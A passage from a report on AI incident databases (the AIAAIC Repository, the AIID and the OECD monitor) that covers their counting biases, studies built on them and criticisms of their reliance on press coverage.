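The old and new figures come from different databases and do not form one series. Comparing the 2023 and 2024 editions would suggest that incidents fell from 260 to 123 in two years, although the AIID's own count rose over that period from fewer than 100. The two sources are easy to confuse because Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) now charts AIID data but keeps "controversies" in its title. An earlier version of the dataset, which survives in Baselight's *Number Of AI Incidents And Controversies, 2012–2021 (AI Index, 2023)*, came from AIAAIC.

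### Why the rise does not measure harm alone

Ngo described the cases as "newly reported", but Pownall and later contributors must have added cases from before June 2019 retrospectively, using whatever coverage they could still find. They could add cases from 2021 soon after the stories came out.

A type of incident can also become more or less common in a database because journalists have changed what they cover. The AI Incident Database's analysis of news reports found that robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robot incidents then declined sharply, and by 2019 journalists had turned to the wider social effects of algorithms.

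Suppose faulty algorithms wrongly refuse 100 loans in 2012 and another 100 in 2021. Few journalists follow the subject in 2012, and they report five of the cases. By 2021 it is a regular news topic, and they report 50. A database that captured every news report would show a tenfold rise, although the number of people harmed had not changed.

Suppose the editor starts work in 2019 and finds only two of the five old stories but 40 of the 50 new ones. The recorded rise is then twentyfold, although the harm is still the same.

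Some of the increase was surely real, since companies and governments used far more AI in 2021 than in 2012, but the counts alone cannot show how much. Reuel reports that the AIID's yearly count grew more than twentyfold between 2013 and 2023, but the AIID opened only in 2020, so its counts for the early years have the same weakness.

### Two recent studies

Researchers kept using the Repository after Stanford stopped. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, a study from the University of Waterloo in Canada, used it to build a taxonomy of privacy and ethical incidents. The researchers considered the Repository the largest and most up-to-date public collection, and found that it contained most of the incidents in both the AIID and the OECD's monitor.

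On 23 September 2024, researchers downloaded 622 reports of events from 2023 and 2024 and selected the 210 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. After removing duplicates, adding new cases until 1 November and screening the reports, they had 202 incidents. Two researchers independently coded the incidents for type, cause, responsible party, source of disclosure and consequences, and met each week to settle disagreements.

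The resulting taxonomy has 13 types of incident across four stages of an AI system's life. Most incidents, 124 of the 202, arose when people applied a system to a particular task. Another 62 arose in deployment, 29 in training and 10 in what companies told users about their systems. Some incidents belong to several stages, so these numbers add up to more than 202. The most common type was fake content, including sexual images made without consent. In 31 incidents, deepfakes posed risks to military, judicial or political affairs. Human actions helped cause 34 per cent of incidents, while technical faults in the AI helped cause 12 per cent.

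The researchers randomly selected 20 reports without a privacy or ethics label and found that 12 still met the study's definitions. If the same share held for all of the roughly 400 unlabelled reports, about 250 more cases would have qualified, which is more than the study analysed. The sample was small, and the researchers saw no new patterns in the 12. Even so, filtering the Repository by issue is likely to miss relevant cases, and the study's percentages may not hold for the cases it missed.

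*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) used the data on a larger scale to examine whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor, merged records that described the same event, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these, and the other 6,129 appeared only in the OECD's monitor. So whether or not AIAAIC covered most of the monitor's incidents in 2024, as the Waterloo researchers claimed, it no longer did by 2026.

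The team had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record and assign it one of 24 types of risk. On a test set of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, which is read like Krippendorff's alpha. The team then compared the incidents with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings from both before and after the event.

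In half of those 1,901 cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In one case from 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed no matching risk in its filings. Pownall was originally interested in the dangers to companies, but a record of those alone would probably leave out much of the harm to the public.

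### Criticisms of the data

The most common criticism of incident databases is that they depend on the press. *From Incidents to Insights* names AIAAIC and the AIID as the two prominent databases and accepts that news stories seldom contain enough technical detail to help a developer avoid the same mistake. It cites one exception, a 2022 study that used detailed reports from public investigators to identify 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Most AI failures have no such reports. The AIID has tried to obtain more detail by seeking responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one.

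AIAAIC partly addresses this limit by also using legal documents and research papers. A court filing can include internal emails or test results that a news story omits. However, no known study has measured how many entries draw on such documents, and AIAAIC's 2023 rules still required coverage in a mainstream outlet.

A better defence is that press reports are useful for other purposes. *From Incidents to Insights* treats them as evidence of how companies, victims and lawmakers react when something goes wrong, and finds cases that caused a public controversy especially informative. AIAAIC deliberately collects controversies, so its data should suit this kind of research, but the study analysed only the AIID, whose data the researchers found easier to work with.

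Press coverage also affects which places and industries appear. When Agarwal and Nene examined the Repository in May 2024, it listed 905 incidents, of which 47 per cent concerned the United States alone. Media, entertainment, sports and the arts made up 21 per cent, the largest share of any sector, while critical infrastructure such as telecommunications and electricity had little coverage. Users can at least measure this imbalance, because AIAAIC has columns for country and sector, which the AIID lacked.

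For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) wanted incidents that affected workers, but the AIID had no direct way to select them. He searched its news reports for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", then read the results and kept 57 of the database's 721 incidents. He warned policymakers that trackers built on news can overrepresent some sectors and depend on how reporters frame events. Ledford did not study AIAAIC, but his warning applies to it too, and its lack of a field for affected parties would make it similarly hard to select incidents by who was affected.

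Collecting more news does not remove this bias. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor's supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. This finds many more cases than human editors can, but it still misses events that the news doesn't cover.

Differences in definition cause a separate problem. Besides the Adobe entry, Agarwal and Nene questioned two of the five other AIAAIC entries from 2024 they examined. One, about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions, did not in their view meet the OECD's definition, which requires harm to people, property or the environment, or a breach of human rights.

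AIAAIC can reply that it covers controversies on purpose, and that a broad record lets researchers apply their own tests, as Raji and colleagues and the Waterloo researchers both did. But this breadth creates extra work for every user and makes the raw total of little use for comparison with other databases. Combining the data is also laborious, because AIAAIC and the AIID have only six fields in common, according to Agarwal and Nene.

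The Repository also still overlaps with the AIID, as it has since Pownall's early contributions to that database. In May 2024 the AIID listed AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 of its 657 incidents. The AIID publishes its submitters' names, which let Agarwal and Nene see that four people had supplied about half of its incidents. AIAAIC keeps its contributors' details private, so outsiders cannot make the same check on the Repository.
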